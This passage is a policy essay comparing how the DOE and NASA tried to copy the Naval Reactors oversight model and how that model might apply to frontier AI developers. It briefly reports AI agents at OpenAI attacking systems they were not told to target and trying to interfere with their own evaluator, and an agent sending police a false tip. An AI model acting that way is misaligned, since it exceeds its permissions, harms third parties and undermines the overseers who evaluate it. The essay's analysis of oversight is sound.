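As Secretary of Energy from March 1989, Admiral James Watkins had legal authority over the sites he wanted to reform, whereas INPO had to persuade the plants' owners. He had previously headed the Navy. Physics Today (1989) calls him one of Rickover's "whiz kids" and credits him with more technical background than any previous secretary.

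By then the department had shut down the reactors that made warhead material at Savannah River in South Carolina because of safety problems. At his confirmation hearing, Watkins said that officials had too often cared more about secrecy and production goals than about safety (Los Angeles Times, *Watkins Pledges Nuclear Safety in Energy Dept*, 1989). He also complained that the weapons complex, unlike nearly every other nuclear organization, had not learned the lessons of Three Mile Island, and he wanted to change its "deeply embedded 35-year culture" (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Nominee Tells Nuclear Goals*).

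In June 1989, the month the FBI raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant over suspected environmental crimes, Watkins announced that teams would check whether the sites obeyed federal and state law. Los Angeles Times' *'New Course' in Nuclear Safety Disclosed* reports that he also planned to change contracts to reward compliance more. The inspectors, who became known as Tiger Teams, had visited 35 sites by 1992, including both weapons and non-weapons laboratories.

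Watkins also brought veterans of the nuclear Navy into the department, which in 1990 issued an order on how to run its facilities. The order included rules for keeping logs, handing over to the next shift and repeating spoken instructions to make sure the listener had understood. Much of it came from INPO's guidelines, so the department picked up some naval habits through the utilities.

But Watkins could not quickly build a staff like Rickover's. The Tiger Teams could find an unlabeled chemical or a missing procedure in a few weeks, but the department would have needed engineers with years of practice to judge a reactor or warhead design. The teams also left after writing up violations, while Rickover's representatives stayed on site. Watkins had copied the inspections without the technical direction behind them. He also planned to reward compliance through contracts, whereas Naval Reactors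 paid a fixed fee.

Many scientists resented the Tiger Teams. They thought rules suited to a plutonium plant made little sense in a physics laboratory, and that the inspectors gave trivial violations too much weight. In 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, concluded that the department was burdening its laboratories with far too much oversight. Some of the scientists' resentment was probably the usual dislike of inspectors, but they had a point, because a researcher may be building equipment that has never existed before, while a submarine crew runs a standard machine by known procedures.

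The restart at Savannah River shows how mixed the results were. After more than three years of repairs and retraining, the department restarted one reactor, K, in December 1991. Within weeks it leaked radioactive water into the Savannah River, and after a short test in 1992 the department put it on standby. By then the Cold War was over and the country needed much less new material for warheads. Many of the plants had stopped producing, so it is hard to judge Watkins's reforms by how safely they ran.

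In *James Watkins*, a 1991 interview, the Los Angeles Times asked Energy Secretary James Watkins what he had accomplished. He first mentioned reorganizing the whole department and setting up the Tiger Teams. The teams ended soon after he left in January 1993, and the advisers who studied the weapons laboratories in 1999 found that most of his changes had disappeared. His program to clean up old weapons sites lasted much longer. ExchangeMonitor's *Former DOE Secretary Watkins Passes Away* (2014) identifies it with today's Office of Environmental Management.

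### NASA studies the Navy

NASA began learning from the Navy before it lost the space shuttle Columbia. In August 2002 its administrator, Sean O'Keefe, started an exchange to compare how the two organizations kept dangerous vehicles safe. NASA (2002) reported in December on SubSafe, the program the Navy created after losing the submarine Thresher. NASA staff had their first detailed meeting with Naval Reactors on January 30, 2003. Columbia was then in orbit with a damaged wing, and it broke up two days later, killing all seven astronauts.

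The exchange resumed in April. NASA reported that July that Naval Reactors had built safety so thoroughly into its engineering that it did not need a separate safety office. Critical decisions required the agreement of the program manager and every technical manager concerned. If nobody disagreed, the managers had to look for objections themselves.

NASA staff also attended a Naval Reactors course on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that Naval Reactors had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 of its people, while NASA had not used any of its own accidents to teach new engineers.

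The Columbia investigators found that NASA had lost much of its ability to act as a smart buyer. In 1996 it had put most shuttle work under a single contract. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and NASA came to rely on its contractors for technical help. It cut mandatory inspections by more than half and described its new role as gaining "insight" into the contractor's work. NASA had also exempted 3,233 shuttle components from its requirements, even though the failure of one could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. More than a third of these exemptions had not been reviewed in ten years.

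During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing because a piece of insulating foam had hit it at launch. Managers refused, which left the engineers to prove the danger without the pictures they needed. The investigators said that managers should instead have had to prove the shuttle was safe.

The investigators recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set technical standards, decide alone whether to grant exemptions, decide which events counted as anomalies and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would pay for it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

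The investigators based the proposed authority on Naval Reactors and SubSafe, but it closely resembles only SubSafe. They wrote that both programs separated technical authority from program management. Naval Reactors is separate from the officials who manage the rest of a submarine, but its director is responsible for the reactor plant's cost and schedule as well as its safety. NASA's own study had listed this "total programmatic and safety responsibility" first among the office's attributes. The proposed authority could have rejected a bad design, but it would not have directed the people who had to produce a better one.

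The comparison with the Navy's safety record was also rather unfair to NASA. The investigators compared 5,500 reactor-years without an accident with about three years of shuttle time in orbit. Rickover could make a reactor plant safer by adding weight, but a shuttle built that way might never have reached orbit. Bowman (2003), the director of Naval Reactors, described his program to the House Science Committee in October 2003 in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman, U.S. Navy*, but said he was not qualified to suggest changes at NASA. In December, NASA (2003) announced that its safety office and the Navy's ship engineers would take part in each other's investigations.

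### How NASA changed the technical authority

NASA first gave the new authority to individual experts, called warrant holders. The chief engineer made each one responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, or for a branch of engineering. They did not report to program managers, and NASA paid for their work from a separate fund. They had equal standing with program managers on human safety.

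A new administrator, Michael Griffin, dropped this arrangement in 2006 and moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's field centers, with a chief engineer for each project. Engineers who already worked on a vehicle would probably understand it better than a distant expert, but they would also work closely with the managers whose requests they had to judge. NASA tried to protect them by having the engineering department evaluate and pay each chief engineer.

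NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains how the later version works. Suppose NASA requires a pressure tank to withstand a certain load, and a project decides to make its tank stronger. The project can later give up the extra strength without permission, but it needs the technical authority's permission to go below NASA's minimum. A refusal is binding unless the project wins an appeal. If the technical authority objects to some other decision, the manager can generally go ahead while the dispute moves up to higher officials, as long as they are told of the plan beforehand.

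One such dispute reached Griffin in 2006, over the second shuttle flight after Columbia. Program managers wanted to launch, but the chief engineer and the head of safety objected because foam might still break off the fuel tank. Griffin sided with the managers, and the shuttle returned safely. In NASA's *From the Administrator*, he wrote that the system had worked well because such an important decision deserved his attention. The system did bring the objection into the open, which had not happened with Columbia. The safe landing does not prove that he was right, since shuttles had often lost foam before Columbia and landed safely.

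NASA's old problem with contractors recurred with Starliner, a Boeing capsule that carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024. According to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and one of the astronauts had to fly it by hand. NASA brought the crew home in a SpaceX capsule instead. Investigators blamed Boeing's engineering. They also blamed NASA's hands-off contract, which had limited what the agency knew about the capsule's development, and a culture that put Boeing's success ahead of technical rigor.

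A technical authority can rule only on problems it knows about, so it may not help much when NASA cannot see how a contractor is developing a spacecraft. But SpaceX developed its successful capsule under the same NASA program, so the style of contract cannot fully explain Starliner's problems. NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, is moving the agency from "insight" back to "oversight". Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports that this includes turning contractor jobs back into government ones. In May 2026 he also announced a reorganization. Eos' *NASA Announces Realignment Toward Human Spaceflight* reports that it would fund the field centers' essential skills whether or not a current mission needed them.

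### Copying habits and copying authority

Training, written procedures and candid reporting were the easiest parts of Rickover's program to copy, because nobody had to give up control of a plant or a spacecraft. Utilities could send reviewers to each other's reactors and keep ownership of their own. NASA could require managers to hear an objection without letting the objector decide.

None of the three attempts created a single owner with the power to approve designs. The utilities had already bought different reactors and did not want to hand them over to a central office. Watkins had the legal authority but served for less than four years, too short to train the engineers he would have needed. NASA deliberately separated technical authority from the managers responsible for results.

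Rickover's warning was probably too strong, because INPO seems to have done much good without design approval. SubSafe is better evidence against the warning. The Columbia investigators traced some of SubSafe's ideas to Naval Reactors, but no one person or office controls it. A submarine's program manager handles cost and schedule, and can relax a safety requirement only if a technical authority and a separate group of inspectors both approve. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and has since lost only Scorpion, which had not completed its SubSafe work. Better submarines must explain some of that improvement. SubSafe also began with an advantage that NASA and the utilities lacked, because the Navy and its shipyards had already spent more than a decade meeting Rickover's demands.

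## Applying the model to AI contractors

Most people who cite Naval Reactors or other nuclear institutions in debates about AI want to borrow only part of them, as the utilities and NASA did. The proposal that follows Rickover's program most closely concerns the Navy's own use of AI. It would not cover frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

### A naval AI office, and control of the developers

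In War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, Navy officers Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez proposed that the Navy's top officer make one person accountable for getting AI-enabled weapons into the fleet. That person would control the program's training and decide whom to admit. The Pentagon's first joint AI center, then still new, would give that person a second set of powers, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did for Rickover.

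Sailors would learn some theory and then train on a particular system, as reactor operators do, and the course would teach them not to trust algorithms blindly. McLemore and Jimenez thought accountable military personnel should oversee these weapons, rather than the companies that build them. But they expected private companies to keep leading in AI. Their office would be a smart buyer of combat systems, and they did not suggest that the Navy should tell those companies how to train their models.

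A detailed plan to put frontier developers under an office like Naval Reactors is much harder to find. Some proposals come close in one respect or another:

- *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses a national project with checks "analogous to the nuclear chain of command", so that no person or group could use a very powerful AI system unchecked. Rickover was more worried about having too many people in charge.
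- *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a board set limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, with more oversight as those systems speed the research up.
- Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that the Commerce Department would sponsor and an outside organization would run.

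The last of these looks most like Bettis on paper, but the laboratory would mainly study and test models, most of them built by others. The Federation also cites experts who think a sponsor should set only "the what" and leave "the how" to the laboratory, whereas Rickover's headquarters decided much of the how.

### The case against

Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government should not own or direct AI companies at all. He was responding partly to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of the largest ones, and partly to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares. Thierer thinks companies discover which ideas work by trying them in the market, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms to support and which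 technical approaches to develop. He also fears that government control would threaten free speech, since AI is an information technology. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

The history of Naval Reactors partly supports Thierer's objection. Rickover chose the firms and the technology, and critics doubted that he was the best judge of what should come next. But the Navy was nearly the only customer for submarine reactors and knew what it wanted. The objection is stronger for an office choosing AI designs, because it would be choosing for millions of users with different needs. It is weaker against an office that could only reject dangerous models, since Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation.

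Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, though she finds the analogy useful for showing how dangerous it is for one person to make decisions that could affect millions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of AI companies also make such decisions alone. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, while a released model does damage later, when people misuse it. Companies also release models for the public to use and improve, which no government has ever done with a nuclear weapon.

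A propulsion reactor is a better comparison for AI than a bomb, because contractors build it slowly and crews run it every day. Gibbons's point about release still applies, since the Navy has never given reactors to the public either. She wants to give the government more time to deal with the threats, not to leave the companies alone.

### Legal authority

The nearest American equivalent to Rickover's headquarters is a small testing center in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that no statute authorizes the center, so a later secretary could probably reorganize or close it without asking Congress. Naval Reactors has had the protection of a statute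 since 1984.

The testing center is also in poor shape. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published by the Associated Press in November 2026, reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired one director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in. The center has stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

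Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring the center more attention and money. The director of Naval Reactors also has access to powerful people, but his eight-year term makes it safer for him to bring them bad news.

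A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. About six months before, the Commerce Secretary had invited the adviser and the director to help manage the center. This arrangement is nearly the reverse of Rickover's dual authority, because several senior officials now share control of one small office.

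Congress has been considering bills that would give the government more information. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how a White House executive order, a bipartisan draft bill and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework all appeared around the beginning of June.

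Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for a stronger power that June in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for mandatory testing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft designs. The advocacy group ARI proposed in August that private examiners might help but only the government should impose binding consequences. Either plan would give officials a veto, but not the day-to-day supervision that Naval Reactors has over Bettis and Knolls.

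*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei offers them as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, which would override state laws.

### How many experts the government would need

Naval Reactors has roughly one government official for every 22 to 32 laboratory employees, depending on who is counted. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited "thousands of candidates" since its founding. That figure does not show how many people it employs now, so the example below assumes a developer with 4,000 employees.

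Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the limit for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times that limit. If two-thirds of the officials cost $500,000 each (twice $250,000) and one-third cost $1.25 million (five times $250,000), the average would be $750,000.

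| | One official per 32 employees | One official per 22 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Officials needed | 125 | 182 |
| Yearly pay at the federal maximum | $31 million | $45 million |
| Yearly pay at industry rates | $94 million | $136 million |

The industry figures are probably somewhat high, because the Federation may have had a lower federal limit in mind. Some of the developer's employees also work in sales or other jobs that need no government counterpart.

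Computing would cost extra. The Federation estimates that testing finished models takes millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. Training a model on the industry's scale to check a developer's methods could cost tens or hundreds of millions. For smaller experiments, one rack-sized AI system costs over $3 million, according to the Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington.

The testing center's whole budget would pay 40 people at the federal maximum and leave nothing for computers. The Institute for Progress wants to give the center at least $84 million and 184 people. In this example, one developer requires almost exactly that many staff at the higher ratio, but the institute lists seven leading American AI companies.

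The $136 million is small by the industry's standards, about a seventh of 1 percent of the cost of one of the $100 billion data centers mentioned in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Finding the people would be harder. Rickover attracted graduates by offering training and responsibility instead of high pay. The Federation thinks a similar appeal could work in AI, because many researchers leave companies for universities despite much lower pay. But they often leave to publish freely, and an official who reviewed a company's secret training methods could publish little about them.

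Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work there is to check. AI systems now do part of the research at these companies, so a developer could double its output without hiring anyone. The government's reviewers would probably need their own AI systems, and they would have to be able to tell when those systems were wrong.

### Approval before training or release

American officials already test some models before the public can use them. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. This access is useful, but the agreements are voluntary and lead only to "voluntary product improvements".

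Officials may have more influence in practice. Hyperdimensional criticizes a US policy of restricting model releases and suggests that the government has been deciding which companies get access. Such informal pressure can stop a release, but it is a poor substitute for design approval. Naval Reactors gives its contractors specifications, so they know what a design must achieve before they submit it.

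Google has proposed a more formal system, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. The plan copies the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices stockbrokers under government supervision. The Hoover Institution's *AI and Global Security* (2026) mentions this body and the nuclear utilities' response to Three Mile Island as precedents.

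A review just before release comes much later than design approval at Naval Reactors, and it can miss harm that happens earlier. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes a case at OpenAI in which a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked computer systems they had not been told to target and tried to interfere with the system that was evaluating them. A release review would not have stopped them, because the attack happened during the evaluation.

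Officials approving a model before training would have to judge it by its plan, including the data, the amount of computing, the training methods and the project's security. Nobody can reliably predict everything a larger model will be able to do, whereas Rickover's engineers could calculate fairly well how a reactor would behave. Approval in stages would therefore make more sense. A developer could train a small version first, then pause the main run at fixed points for tests the model had to pass before training continued.

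The small version would be an imperfect prototype, because Rickover's prototypes were full-scale. But once an AI model exists, testers can run thousands of copies through dangerous situations in a sealed computer system, which the Navy could never do with a submarine.

### Representatives inside the company

The proposal closest to Rickover's on-site representatives came in September, when Amodei (2026) suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to do this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said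 OpenAI would too.

Such evaluators could learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as that a team had skipped a safety check to meet a deadline or that engineers had explained away a strange result. But they would be in a weaker position than a Naval Reactors representative, because they would hold a company to the practices it claimed to follow, whereas Rickover's people enforced standards the government had set. The Associated Press also points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without their evaluations.

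The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar weakness. President Trump and six technology companies signed it, and the Associated Press reported at the time that it covered internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies complied.

The Institute for Progress would instead station the testing center's staff inside the companies. These officials would keep the government informed about research projects, internal uses of AI and attitudes to risk. It would help that their careers would not depend on the company, and the center could easily copy Rickover's practice of having representatives write to him directly each week. They would still need authority to act on what they saw. Rickover's representatives at Shippingport had such authority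 and used it only twice in 25 years. An official who could pause a training run might use the power just as rarely, but an unnecessary pause could make a developer lose part of its lead.

Rickover's ban on socializing would be hard to enforce in the AI industry. Many AI researchers already know one another, and an evaluator might hope to work later for the company being evaluated. A rule against taking such a job for several years would help, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

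### Replacing the operator

No American official can replace the company that runs a frontier AI laboratory. The government could put Fluor in charge of Bettis and Knolls because it owned both laboratories, but Anthropic and OpenAI own their models. If the government tried to put another company in charge, many of the researchers could leave for a competitor. The engineers at Bettis had far fewer places to go, because hardly anyone else designs naval reactors.

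Government shares in an AI company would not solve this. A shareholder with enough votes can replace the managers, but the new managers would have the same commercial reasons to hurry. The government would also profit from releases it might need to block. At Bettis, neither the government nor the contractor sells a product to the public.

The national laboratory proposed by the Federation of American Scientists would have a replaceable operator, but it would not give the government any control over the companies whose models it tested. Recent laboratories of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up.

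### What a contract could fix

Naval Reactors gets much of its control from contracts and from owning the sites. How far could a contract make an AI company more like Bettis?

Private ownership and commercial revenue would be the first problem. A contract could create a separate government project inside a developer, with its own staff and computers, as Westinghouse created a division for the submarine reactor. Officials could approve designs and control the budget within that project, but they would have no authority over the rest of the company unless the government bought it or passed a law. A developer that disliked the terms could also decline the contract because it has many other customers, whereas Westinghouse had needed Rickover to get into the reactor business.

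The pace of change is easier to accommodate. Hyperdimensional explains that a developer recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of review is expensive. A contract could set deadlines for the reviewers and pay the developer for delays that turned out to be unnecessary. It could also let officials follow the training from the start, so they would have less to learn at the end. None of this would slow down a competitor that had no such contract. A law that covered every developer would be fairer, although foreign companies might still gain an advantage.

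It is harder to specify how a model should behave than to specify a weld, which an inspector can compare with a drawing. A contract could not define good behavior completely, because nobody can list every situation in which an AI agent might do something harmful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by the Associated Press, gives the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. A test that checked only the booking would miss the mistake. To help catch such mistakes, the contract could require the developer to record every step and let officials read the records.

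Carnegie Endowment (2025) offers a partial answer by proposing to regulate everything a developer does that creates risk, including how it guards research secrets and watches for employees who might sabotage safety systems. It is much easier to write rules for these practices and inspect compliance. Rickover's experience also suggests that oversight can work even when specifications are incomplete. His vague 1949 contract with Westinghouse worked because his engineers could judge the results from day to day. It is less certain that anyone can judge an AI system that well.

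Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about this. Amodei believes careful training, testing and monitoring can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low for the much more powerful ones it is trying to build. An office that enforced good engineering could do a great deal if Amodei is right, but if Mowshowitz is right, it might supervise every step competently and still approve a system nobody could control.

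A contract can reduce the risk of copying but never remove it. A thief can copy a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, leave the original in place and run the copy anywhere. Nobody could duplicate one of Australia's welded reactor units by sending a file. The government could require guards, isolated computers and background checks, and could refuse to pay a contractor that neglected them, but no contract could bring back a stolen copy. A contract would also have to forbid the developer from publishing the weights, because security can't protect weights that are already public.

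Finally, AI can fail far from the laboratory. A naval reactor stays inside a ship with a crew that the program has trained. AI agents work on other people's computers, and one recently sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A contract could limit who uses a model and require the developer to monitor users and cut off access. It could also specify who pays for damage, as the government does for nuclear accidents. But people who never dealt with the developer could still be harmed, and users with their own copy of the model could ignore the restrictions.

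A contract would therefore work best for a model that the government commissioned, kept on its own computers and made available only to trained users. It would help least with a model that a private company developed with its own money and sold around the world, which is how frontier developers earn their income.

### Who would decide in an international project

Some supporters of slowing AI development want several governments to act together. Amodei's plan includes coordination among democratic countries and, later, with authoritarian ones. A jointly run laboratory would go further, and its members would have to agree on whose official could approve a training run and who could overrule that official. American transfers of submarine technology are not much of a precedent, because each government kept the right to make its own decisions.

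Rickover would have insisted on making one person responsible. In an essay reprinted in Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors*, he wrote of programs run by committees that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible". But in the same essay he called for an independent check on his own work, so he did not think the responsible person should go unchecked.

A joint project could combine the two. The member governments would appoint a director for a fixed term and agree on limits in advance, much like the board in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Within those limits, the director would decide alone and be accountable for the result. Removing the director early would require the members' agreement, much as it requires the agreement of two secretaries at Naval Reactors. Because sovereign governments, unlike the secretaries, have no president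 above them, the treaty would have to specify what happens when they disagree.

The members of a joint laboratory could make it easier to stop work than to start it. Rickover and Duquesne Light briefly agreed on such a rule for the tests at Shippingport, and the laboratory could let any member halt a training run. One government might abuse this to hold back the others, so a halt could expire after a few weeks unless an independent technical panel supported it. The panel would then make the final decision on safety, and the members would have to trust its experts as much as Congress trusted Rickover.

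The country with the data center would still have an advantage, because its government could send police into the building and seize the computers. Members could reduce this risk by dividing the equipment among several countries or by requiring officials from more than one country to unlock the model. They would also need a way to detect secret work elsewhere. The Institute for Progress describes devices that could show how a data center was being used without revealing its secrets, but says the technology is immature and that barely 50 people worldwide are working on it.
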